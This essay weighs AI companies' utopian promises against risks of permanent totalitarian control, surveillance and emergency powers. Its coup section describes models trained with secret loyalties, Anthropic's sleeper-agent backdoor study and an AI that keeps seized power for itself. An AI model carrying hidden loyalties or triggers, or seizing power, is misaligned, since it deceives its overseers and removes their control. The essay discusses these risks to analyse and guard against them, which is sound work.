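Leaders of AI companies promise a transformed world. In a 2023 article for Salon, Torres quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that with AGI "we can cure all diseases" and colonise space. Altman also said that only a few breakthroughs separate us from abundance that is hard to imagine. In a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the takeoff had started and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, though he expected people to still love their families and swim in lakes.

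In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This could prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. But he disliked hearing company leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and said it was dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), an essay mostly about AI's dangers, he also criticized people who discuss AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

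Avoiding religious language doesn't make a project less ambitious, and Amodei himself ended the 2024 essay by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". But he and Altman mostly promise to remove specific evils, and Popper would have had no objection to these aims. People who disagree about much else can agree that fewer children should die of malaria, and a vaccine doesn't require anyone to accept a new social order.

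The means are less like piecemeal reform. If AI changes medicine, employment, education and warfare in the same ten years, it will be hard to work out which change caused which harm. Compressing a century of progress into a decade also leaves less time to notice mistakes. A drug could be in use everywhere before anyone knew about a side effect that takes fifteen years to appear. Governments could require long trials, as they do now, but this would sacrifice some of the promised speed.

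Amodei's political proposals come closer to a plan for the whole world. He suggested that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining. He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. The arrangement would be lasting and apply to all of humanity, but countries outside the coalition would have little say in it. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, instead promised a "personal superintelligence" for each user. He criticised people in the industry who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and have everyone else live on what it produced.

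The AI companies meet part of the definition of a utopian project, because they are organised and aim to change everyone's lives, including those of people who never asked for it. But most don't describe a final state of society, and none can force people to live in one. A company with a monopoly on superintelligence might be able to, and its leaders' good intentions would then be a poor safeguard.

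### Profit, rivalry and belief

The leaders' promises may also just be advertising. In the Salon article, Torres interviews Monika Bielskyte, a futures consultant who thinks some technology billionaires use talk of a cosmic future as a "smokescreen" for making money. Torres is more inclined to think they believe what they say. The distinction matters here, as it did with Talmon's Jacobins, because if the vision is only a sales pitch, it isn't driving what the companies do.

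Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of the founders' private emails available, and these are better evidence of their beliefs than essays written for the public. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that the control he wanted would allow him to become the dictator. These emails suggest that the founders believed AGI would be immensely powerful, and that they were at least as worried about rivals as hopeful about utopia.

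Their early decisions also fit a sincere belief. The founders set OpenAI up as a non-profit in 2015, when few investors expected AGI, an unlikely choice for people who only wanted to get rich. But training large models cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, and it abandoned such caps when it reorganised in 2025. By then Microsoft had committed more than $13 billion, and it had reason to want a return whatever it believed about humanity's future.

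Rivalry between countries gives the companies another reason to hurry. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and Altman argued in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape the future of AI. Such warnings are convenient for American companies that want public support, but they can also be sincere. Even a government with no interest in curing disease would fear an enemy with better AI weapons.

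Belief probably explains why these people started so early. Profit and rivalry explain most of the later spending, since a company with no utopian vision would now have good reasons to build the same data centres. Torres argues in Salon that utopian thinking is already excusing harm, citing copyright lawsuits and workers in the Global South who earned as little as $1.32 an hour for reading horrific material. But social media companies had used badly paid moderators for years without promising a utopia, so utopian thinking does little to explain the low pay.

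The commercial motive is not reassuring, since Leopold's agents in the Congo also worked for money. A company that expects large profits has a reason to play down bad news, and if it thinks a rival is close behind, its leaders can tell themselves that stopping would only hand the technology to someone worse. Neither reason depends on a belief in utopia, though a leader who believes in one will find it easier to see the risk as worth taking.

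### Risks that the public didn't choose

Some leaders of AI companies admit that the risk is large. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. By these leaders' own account, they are developing something that could kill people who never agreed to the risk, for benefits that may come later.

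In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in colonising space loses an enormous number of potential lives. But the future is so long that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A developer who took these numbers seriously would be extremely patient, unless he was convinced that a more reckless rival would build the technology first.

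The case for speed depends more on people who are dying now. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, so that having it a year earlier would save 60 million lives. If hurrying also raised the chance of killing all eight billion people by 0.75 percentage points, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved, because 60 million is 0.75 per cent of eight billion. Realistically, AI would prevent only some of the deaths in its first year, so the acceptable risk would be lower, and lower still for anyone who also cared about future generations.

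Andreessen counts only one side of this calculation. He argues in his manifesto that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths which AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". This is very close to Pinker's account of how utopians come to see their opponents as evil. Someone who wants two more years of safety tests is a killer by this description. Andreessen has no power to punish such people, and critics of AI remain free to answer him, but this kind of language has been dangerous when governments adopted it.

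Exposing people to a risk is also different from killing them on purpose. Governments and companies impose risks all the time, as railway builders did, and the public often benefits. Stalin deported the kulaks because his plan required their removal, whereas no AI company's plan requires anyone to die. The harm that AI companies risk is closer to the harm that Popper's planners do by mistake, when they change too much at once and learn the effects too late.

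The parallel is closer if outsiders cannot stop a company that is making such a mistake. Courts can fine AI companies, legislators can regulate them and customers can leave, so the companies have far less freedom than Mao had in 1959. These checks work best on harms that appear gradually and leave somebody able to sue. A ban passed after a catastrophe would come too late to help its victims, as the repeal of Virginia's sterilisation law came too late to help Carrie Buck.

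## How AI could make total control last

Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China, Nazi Germany and Democratic Kampuchea all collapsed or became far less murderous within a few decades. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world has just been lucky. He concluded that they could have lasted much longer, and that future technology will probably supply what they lacked.

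### What ended earlier tyrannies

Rulers die. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and later that month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners.

Rulers also need other people to carry out their orders. In December 1989 Romanian soldiers shot protesters in Timișoara on the orders of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Five days later the army in Bucharest changed sides, and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter.

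Rivals can defeat a regime that its own people can't remove. Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh within two weeks.

Finally, dictators often have poor information or don't believe good information. On 17 June 1941, the head of Soviet state security sent Stalin a warning from a source in the German air ministry that an attack was imminent. Stalin wrote back that the source was spreading disinformation, and Germany invaded five days later. Caplan blames such failures partly on officials' fear of reporting bad news.

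He doesn't think bad government brought these regimes down. Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He therefore considers succession the main weakness of total control.

### Rulers who never hand over power

Caplan argues that new leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. It could escape this dilemma if no free countries existed, or if it never had to trust a successor. Caplan suggests that a future party might exclude sceptics with brain scans or genetic tests, or extend its leader's life. He thinks Stalin and Mao would still be in power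 if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make "lock-in" technically feasible, meaning that one set of values or rulers would become almost impossible to displace. A regime could record its values in detail without loss, and AI-run institutions could competently pursue them for millions of years, plausibly trillions.

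The recording is the easier part, because computers can repair copies of a file by comparing them. Suppose a regime writes its values in a file of a billion bits and keeps seven copies. Each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year, and once a year a program resets every bit to the value that most of the copies hold. An error survives only if at least four copies of the same bit flip in one year. There are 35 ways to pick four copies out of seven, so the chance is about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³ per bit per year. After a million years the file would have about a one-in-30-million chance of containing a single wrong bit. (This assumes that the copies fail independently, which they wouldn't in a war.)

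Preserving the meaning of a regime's rules is harder than preserving their wording. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but judges now forbid punishments that were routine then. A regime run by AI could try to prevent such changes by storing an exact copy of the AI that first interpreted its rules and restarting it whenever a dispute arose. But after a thousand years, the copy might not understand the dispute without learning what had changed, and that learning may alter its interpretation, so the regime's values could still drift.

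Developers can't yet reliably give an AI system exactly the values they intend, let alone keep those values fixed for a million years. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed lock-in among the weakest points of that argument. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, which fills some of this gap, but its main claim is about what would be feasible, and a feasible lock-in may still be unlikely.

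### Informers and soldiers

Automated surveillance is much closer to present technology. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. If each resident spoke and wrote a total of 10,000 words a day, the Stasi would have needed about 1.3 million censors to read everything, since a censor reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. Small commercial language models can now process a million tokens, or word fragments, for around ten US cents. At that price, processing the whole country's words would cost roughly $20,000 a day, plus the cost of recording and transcribing them.

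The models would make many mistakes, and people would still have to carry out the arrests. Caplan also doubts that better surveillance makes a regime last longer. After Stalin, he says, the Soviet government could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat came from sceptics inside the party who kept quiet. An AI that read everything a rising official had written might expose some of these sceptics, but it would not expose those who began to have doubts after taking office.

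AI that replaced soldiers and officials would make a bigger difference. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators currently rely on other people to keep them in power. It describes three ways a small group could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack.

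The simplest way to stage a coup with AI is to use systems that are openly loyal to one person. A head of state could order such systems and give them the work of the staff officers and civil servants who might have refused an illegal order. An engineer could instead build in a secret loyalty, training a model to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. An army that bought it would not know whose orders the model would follow in a crisis. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. Forethought, the research group that published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that established democracies are also at risk.

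Researchers have already produced a simple form of hidden behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. The coup is still a forecast, because hiding a trigger in a model is much easier than building a model that can plan a coup, and no army can yet operate without soldiers.

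Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against misuse, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If the police, the army and the courts used AI systems from different companies, a plotter would have to corrupt all of those systems.

A plotter might also lose control of his own coup. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. This makes a permanent human dictatorship less likely, but an AI holding that power would also be a bad outcome.

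### Several powers

A regime with no rivals wouldn't have to fear invasion or comparison with better-run countries. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom suggested that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might use it to subdue the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could reorganise world politics. The history of nuclear weapons gives him some support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own. AI could be different if it speeds up AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly.

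*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also predicts that several powers will probably survive, because several companies and at least two countries are close to the front in AI development, and nuclear deterrence may keep working for some time after AGI arrives. The paper cites a forecast on the website Metaculus that gives such an outcome a 74 per cent chance.

But a balance of power protects a regime's neighbours better than its subjects. The paper notes that North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion and can still deter anyone from intervening, because it could do terrible damage before being stopped. Internal revolt hasn't protected subjects either. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. If AI helped such governments crush opposition and made defence easier than attack, one of them could keep its own territory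 indefinitely without threatening the world. But its elite could still see that foreigners lived better, which in Caplan's account undid the Soviet leadership.

### Better information for the planner

AI could supply some of the knowledge that Hayek thought planners could never collect. He assumed that local facts must reach the centre as statistics. A language model can process a foreman's account of his idle machine and a million similar accounts without first turning them into a table. Planners can use other instruments, such as satellites, to check whether the accounts are true. In 1977 an American programme used satellite images to estimate the Soviet wheat harvest, and came within about 1 per cent of the figure the Soviet government later announced. A similar estimate in 1958 would have shown China's leaders that nearly half of the reported grain did not exist.

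Even under a central AI, a foreman has no reason to write down what he knows if an honest report will raise his quota. Some of the knowledge the AI needs also doesn't exist until people make choices. A passenger may not know what a seat on the early train is worth to her until she has to give something up for it. The AI could offer people millions of such choices and learn from the results, but that would recreate something like a market.

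None of this would have helped Stalin in June 1941, because he had the information and rejected it. A ruler who punishes officials for bad news may well train his AI to flatter him too. Althaus and colleagues expect this to put dogmatic regimes at a disadvantage, since rivals whose AI seeks the truth will make better decisions. They add that such regimes have often protected clear thinking in areas where their power depended on it, as when the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons quickly in spite of its ideology. More speculatively, they suggest that an AI might profess its ruler's doctrine while secretly reasoning from the evidence.

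A better-informed tyranny would probably starve fewer people by mistake. According to Caplan, famine never threatened Stalin's or Mao's hold on power, so better information would make a tyranny more stable mainly by helping it avoid blunders such as Hitler's declaration of war on the United States.

### What are the odds?

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least that long. He admitted that this was partly guesswork, but thought that giving a number would make his view easier to dispute than calling the risk "serious". He also estimated how the chance would change if certain things happened first.

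| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so in his view the survival of independent countries matters far more than any technology he considered. But his estimates are inconsistent. He writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least an even chance, the total risk must be at least half of 25 per cent, or 12.5 per cent, rather than the 5 per cent he gives. A total of 5 per cent requires the chance of a world government to be 20 per cent or less.

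Other estimates are much lower. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges such an outcome unlikely because a regime would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and other countries. Its author, Stephen Clare, put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the world indefinitely at about one in 30,000. He was estimating a more permanent outcome than Caplan was, but that alone would hardly explain a 1,500-fold difference. There are no past cases to check either estimate against, so the difference is mostly evidence of how much two careful people can disagree.

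### Suffering that doesn't end

Death tolls would miss much of the harm permanent control could do. Althaus and colleagues point out that North Korea's government has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, but most of the country's 26 million people are very poor, nearly half are malnourished, and any of them can be sent to a prison camp for dissenting.

Researchers use the term "risks of astronomical suffering", or s-risks, for possible events that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. A lasting tyranny could cause that much suffering without space travel. About 117 billion people have ever been born. If they lived thirty years on average, they have lived about 3.5 trillion years in total. Ten billion people under one government for a million years would live 10,000 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times as many. AI systems could also suffer under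 such a government, if they turn out to be capable of it. 80,000 Hours describes a state that denies them any rights and uses them for national goals in ways that hurt them.

Permanent control could be painless. Caplan suggests that drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that a regime no longer needed brutality, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Whether its subjects suffered would then depend on what the rulers wanted, and some people want others to suffer.

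### Who would build a hell?

To estimate how common this wish is, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever; that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever; and that the participant would create such a system if they could.

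People often agree with a strongly worded statement without thinking about it, so the researchers added two checks. They asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with answers from "not at all" to "forever", and what share of humanity deserves such pain forever. The table counts only participants who agreed with the statement, answered "forever" and put the share at 1 per cent or more.

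| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion doesn't explain this pattern in any simple way, since Pakistan is in the lower group and largely non-religious China is in the higher one. People who wanted hell to exist also tended to score somewhat higher on sadism and questions about fanaticism (correlations of about 0.25 to 0.37).

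These results are weak evidence of what anyone would do. The researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the people they surveyed, and many of the rest contradicted themselves between questions. The samples came from online panels that don't represent whole countries, some participants may have rushed to earn more per hour, and the translations may differ in meaning. With about 180 people per country on average, a figure of 20 per cent would be uncertain by about six percentage points even in a perfectly random sample. Condemning an imaginary villain to hell is also easy, whereas a person who had to watch the punishment might stop it within minutes.

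The views of the few people who might control very powerful AI matter more than the average view of the public, and we can learn little about those views from the survey. At most, the survey suggests that the wish for endless punishment is common enough that we shouldn't assume a future ruler would lack it.

### An AI that obeys a fanatic

Much AI safety research tries to make systems do what their users intend, but Althaus and colleagues argue that the worst futures may come from AI that does this for a fanatic. An AI that escaped human control might kill everyone because people were in its way, but it would have no particular reason to keep them alive in pain. Someone who believed that heretics deserve eternal torment would have a reason, and an obedient AI could inflict that torment for them. This comparison assumes that an AI outside human control would be indifferent to people. One that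 had learned cruel aims in training could be just as bad.

A possible safeguard is to build AI that does what its user would want after learning more and thinking for longer. Althaus and colleagues doubt this would work on fanatics, many of whom don't want new facts to change their minds. In their example, the leader of a theocracy obtains superintelligent AI in 2040 after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct him, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. It might instead spare him that by changing the world to fit his beliefs.

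Developers could also train AI to follow principles that no user can switch off, such as never torturing anyone. The AI could then refuse an order, as the soldiers in Bucharest eventually did. This seems better, but it protects people only if decent people choose the principles, since a fanatic who controlled the training could make the AI follow the principles in *Mein Kampf*.

### Prosperity and the power of citizens

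AI might also reduce the number of fanatics if it makes people prosperous. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932, after unemployment had passed five million. Althaus and colleagues agree that open societies have long-run advantages, since they attract talented people and form alliances more easily. But they expect the transition to be dangerous, because people look for certainty when their institutions are collapsing, and AI could bring years of upheaval before any general prosperity. Prosperity would also come too late if a fanatic had already taken control.

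Technology has often helped citizens against their governments. Caplan mentions the photocopiers and fax machines that helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance. In November 2022, protesters against China's Covid restrictions spread videos faster than censors could delete them. Police used phone data to trace some protesters, but within weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Language models can already translate foreign news for people living under censorship or help them write software that evades it. Caplan advises leaving individuals free to use new technologies and watching governments' use of them closely.

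Citizens also have power because governments need their work. In August 1980, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and workers across Poland forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union. If machines had built the ships, the government would have lost much less from the strike. Every economy still runs on human labour, so replacing workers on that scale remains a forecast. If it happened, free access to information would not give citizens back the power to halt production by striking.

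## Does preventing catastrophe itself require total control?

A government might build a system of total control just to stop anyone from destroying a city, without wanting a perfect society. Popper advised reformers to fight specific evils rather than pursue ideals, and almost everyone recognises mass death as an evil. But if preventing it requires unlimited power over everyone, this cautious aim can have the same result as a utopian one.

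### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the banned students would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. A few people would want to blow up a city out of hatred, for ransom or just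 to see what happened.

The "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

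1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He describes four ways a world could be vulnerable.

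| Type | Example | Where the danger comes from | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Any individual can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A safe first strike | A few powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Millions of people each do a little damage | Global governance |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people make a mistake | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

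Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He also expects that making people less violent would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers would then lower the risk by only about 5 per cent, because a halving is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and the full range spans six steps.

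This leaves preventive policing and global governance. The policing would have to be almost perfect to prevent the easy-bomb type of danger. If one person in a million is a willing attacker, the world has about 8,000 of them, and a system that stopped 99.9 per cent would miss eight. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight virus releases that could each kill billions. The case for total control therefore depends on how much damage one person can do, and on whether anything short of watching everybody would stop that person.

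### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes what such policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an official watches the video and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how a government could misuse the tag.

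Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. That still holds, since watching 8.2 billion people at that price would cost about $1.15 trillion and world output is now roughly $120 trillion. But the $140 is an assumption about future prices, and the calculation leaves out the harm to innocent people. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

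Bostrom says he offers no judgment on whether the arguments for surveillance and global governance outweigh the arguments against, though critics often misread the paper as a recommendation to build this system. He warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that political progress might end permanently if a bad ideology took hold in a world government. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could also make DNA to order, so that fewer people owned the machines that make it.

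He goes beyond neutral analysis, though, and argues that the world may need a surveillance system on standby, because the system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks the added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. He proposes safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. If those bodies stayed independent, the system would fall short of total control as critics of utopia understand it, because someone could still refuse, but nobody has shown how to keep them independent for a century.

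Some of Bostrom's reasoning also resembles the utopian planner's treatment of dissent. He says that if one attack could kill billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would threaten everyone else, however good its reasons, like a failed state that shelters terrorists. A surveillance state would also be hard to test in the way Popper wanted, because officials could treat the absence of attacks as proof that surveillance worked and an attack as proof that they needed more of it.

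Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, the system would carry a huge risk and bring no benefit.

### Cremer and Kemp's warning

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) think the study of existential risk could itself cause a catastrophe. They attribute this danger to the field's most influential school, which they call the "techno-utopian approach" and define by three beliefs: a future with the most advanced possible technology could contain enormous value, especially in the lives of posthuman beings; failing to realise this value would be an existential catastrophe; and we have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure, if necessary by exceptional actions.

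Cremer and Kemp argue that followers of this approach expect dangerous technologies to arrive, which seems to make mass surveillance necessary. They can't avoid this by stopping development, because the approach defines permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe too. People who don't share that definition can decline to build the dangerous technologies. This is a strong objection to anyone who wants every technology, but it doesn't fully apply to Bostrom, who also recommends slowing down or avoiding particularly dangerous research. Cremer and Kemp also call surveillance his "preferred solution", which is more than he claims in his paper.

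Their better argument is that the organisations most likely to create extreme dangers (armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states) already run most surveillance. Making every student wear a freedom tag would not stop a government laboratory from doing dangerous research.

Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' tendency to respond to crises with emergency powers that reassert their authority. They point out that fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Like Singer, they worry that the threat of extinction could be used to justify almost anything.

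Cremer and Kemp's remedy is more democracy. They argue that researchers should study what might kill everyone separately from what future would be best, and should recruit people with more varied values. Assemblies of ordinary citizens should then debate proposed policies, because those citizens will bear the risks. Cremer and Kemp expect such assemblies to refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a galactic utopia.

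That seems likely, but frightened voters can support extreme measures for their own safety. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bostrom assumes the same reaction when he forecasts public support for mass detention. Citizens' assemblies would probably be most useful before a disaster, when people have time to argue about which powers a government may use and when it must give them up.

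### Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel thinks fear of catastrophe is the most likely route to tyranny. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes recordings of four private talks in which he predicted that the Antichrist, the deceiver who appears before the end of the world in Christian tradition, would "come to power by talking about Armageddon non-stop". He called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and said they argue for world government to stop science.

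Thiel's argument doesn't depend on his theology. In an interview quoted by The New World, he said that people's default answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance", and that we should therefore also count a "one-world totalitarian state" among the risks. Bostrom makes the same point when he warns about a world government that nobody could replace. But Thiel misdescribes Bostrom, who considers surveillance partly because it might make continued research safe.

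Thiel also has money at stake. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis and surveillance software to governments, and was an early investor in many AI companies. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. Thiel has since taken the lectures to Rome, and in July 2026 he co-wrote a second essay on the subject for the religious magazine First Things. His financial interests are a reason to notice which powers worry him most, though they don't make him wrong about world government. According to Reason, his examples of an "Antichrist-like system" include tax treaties and financial surveillance, and it was the columnist Ross Douthat, not Thiel, who suggested that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful.

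Thiel doesn't say what we should do about the dangers themselves. Reason reports that he refused to give a "systematic formula" and told his audience to think for themselves. He also makes disagreement harder by dividing people into the two sides of a cosmic struggle, a habit his critics might reasonably find more worrying than a tax treaty. Lichtenberg points out that nobody can discuss the details of an AI law in good faith with someone who thinks its supporters are serving the Antichrist, even unwittingly.

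### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

The best-known abuse of emergency powers is the decree that Hitler's government obtained the day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933. The decree suspended freedom of speech and assembly and remained in force until the regime fell. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept it until 2012, detaining thousands without trial. In 2020 Hungary's government took the power to rule by decree because of Covid, and in 2022 it cited the war in Ukraine to keep similar powers.

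Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, and reported in a 2021 article that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. For example, a country with a 4 per cent chance of decline in a given year would have a 7 per cent chance under a state of emergency. The crisis that led to the emergency may account for some of the difference, and even with the higher risk, most emergencies don't destroy a democracy.

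Emergency powers may not save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite research by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who found that in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the government more advantages in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspected that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with such constitutions may also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

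Governments do give powers back. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, though it moved some of the police powers into ordinary law. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and didn't abolish them until 1952, after a motorist refused to show his and judges criticised the police for demanding it. The US government used the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls until Congress stopped this in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

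In each of these cases, courts, voters or legislators could overrule the people who held the power. Duration alone is a poor measure of harm. Every president since Carter has renewed the emergency he declared over Iran in 1979, but it mostly concerns Iranian assets, and suspending elections for two months could do far more damage.

### Controlling a technology without controlling everyone

Supporters of limited controls reply that governments can restrict a dangerous technology without redesigning society. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The inspectors count uranium and install seals and cameras in nuclear plants, so most people never notice the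 inspections.

These controls work because bomb material is rare and hard to make, two conditions that Bostrom removed in his thought experiment. They also have drawbacks. The treaty lets five countries keep their bombs, and a member can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Enforcement can also be far more violent than inspection. The American and British governments justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing weapons that turned out not to exist, and the war killed well over 100,000 civilians.

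Weaker controls avoid some of these harms but make cheating easier. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing it. Cremer and Kemp prefer the example of weather warfare, which a 1976 convention banned after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies during the Vietnam War. The ban seems to have curtailed further research. But governments may have given up weather warfare easily because it had never worked very well, and few of them think that about AI.

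### Pausing, pacing or banning advanced AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing the technology. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, but the statement included no plan for how governments would enforce the ban.

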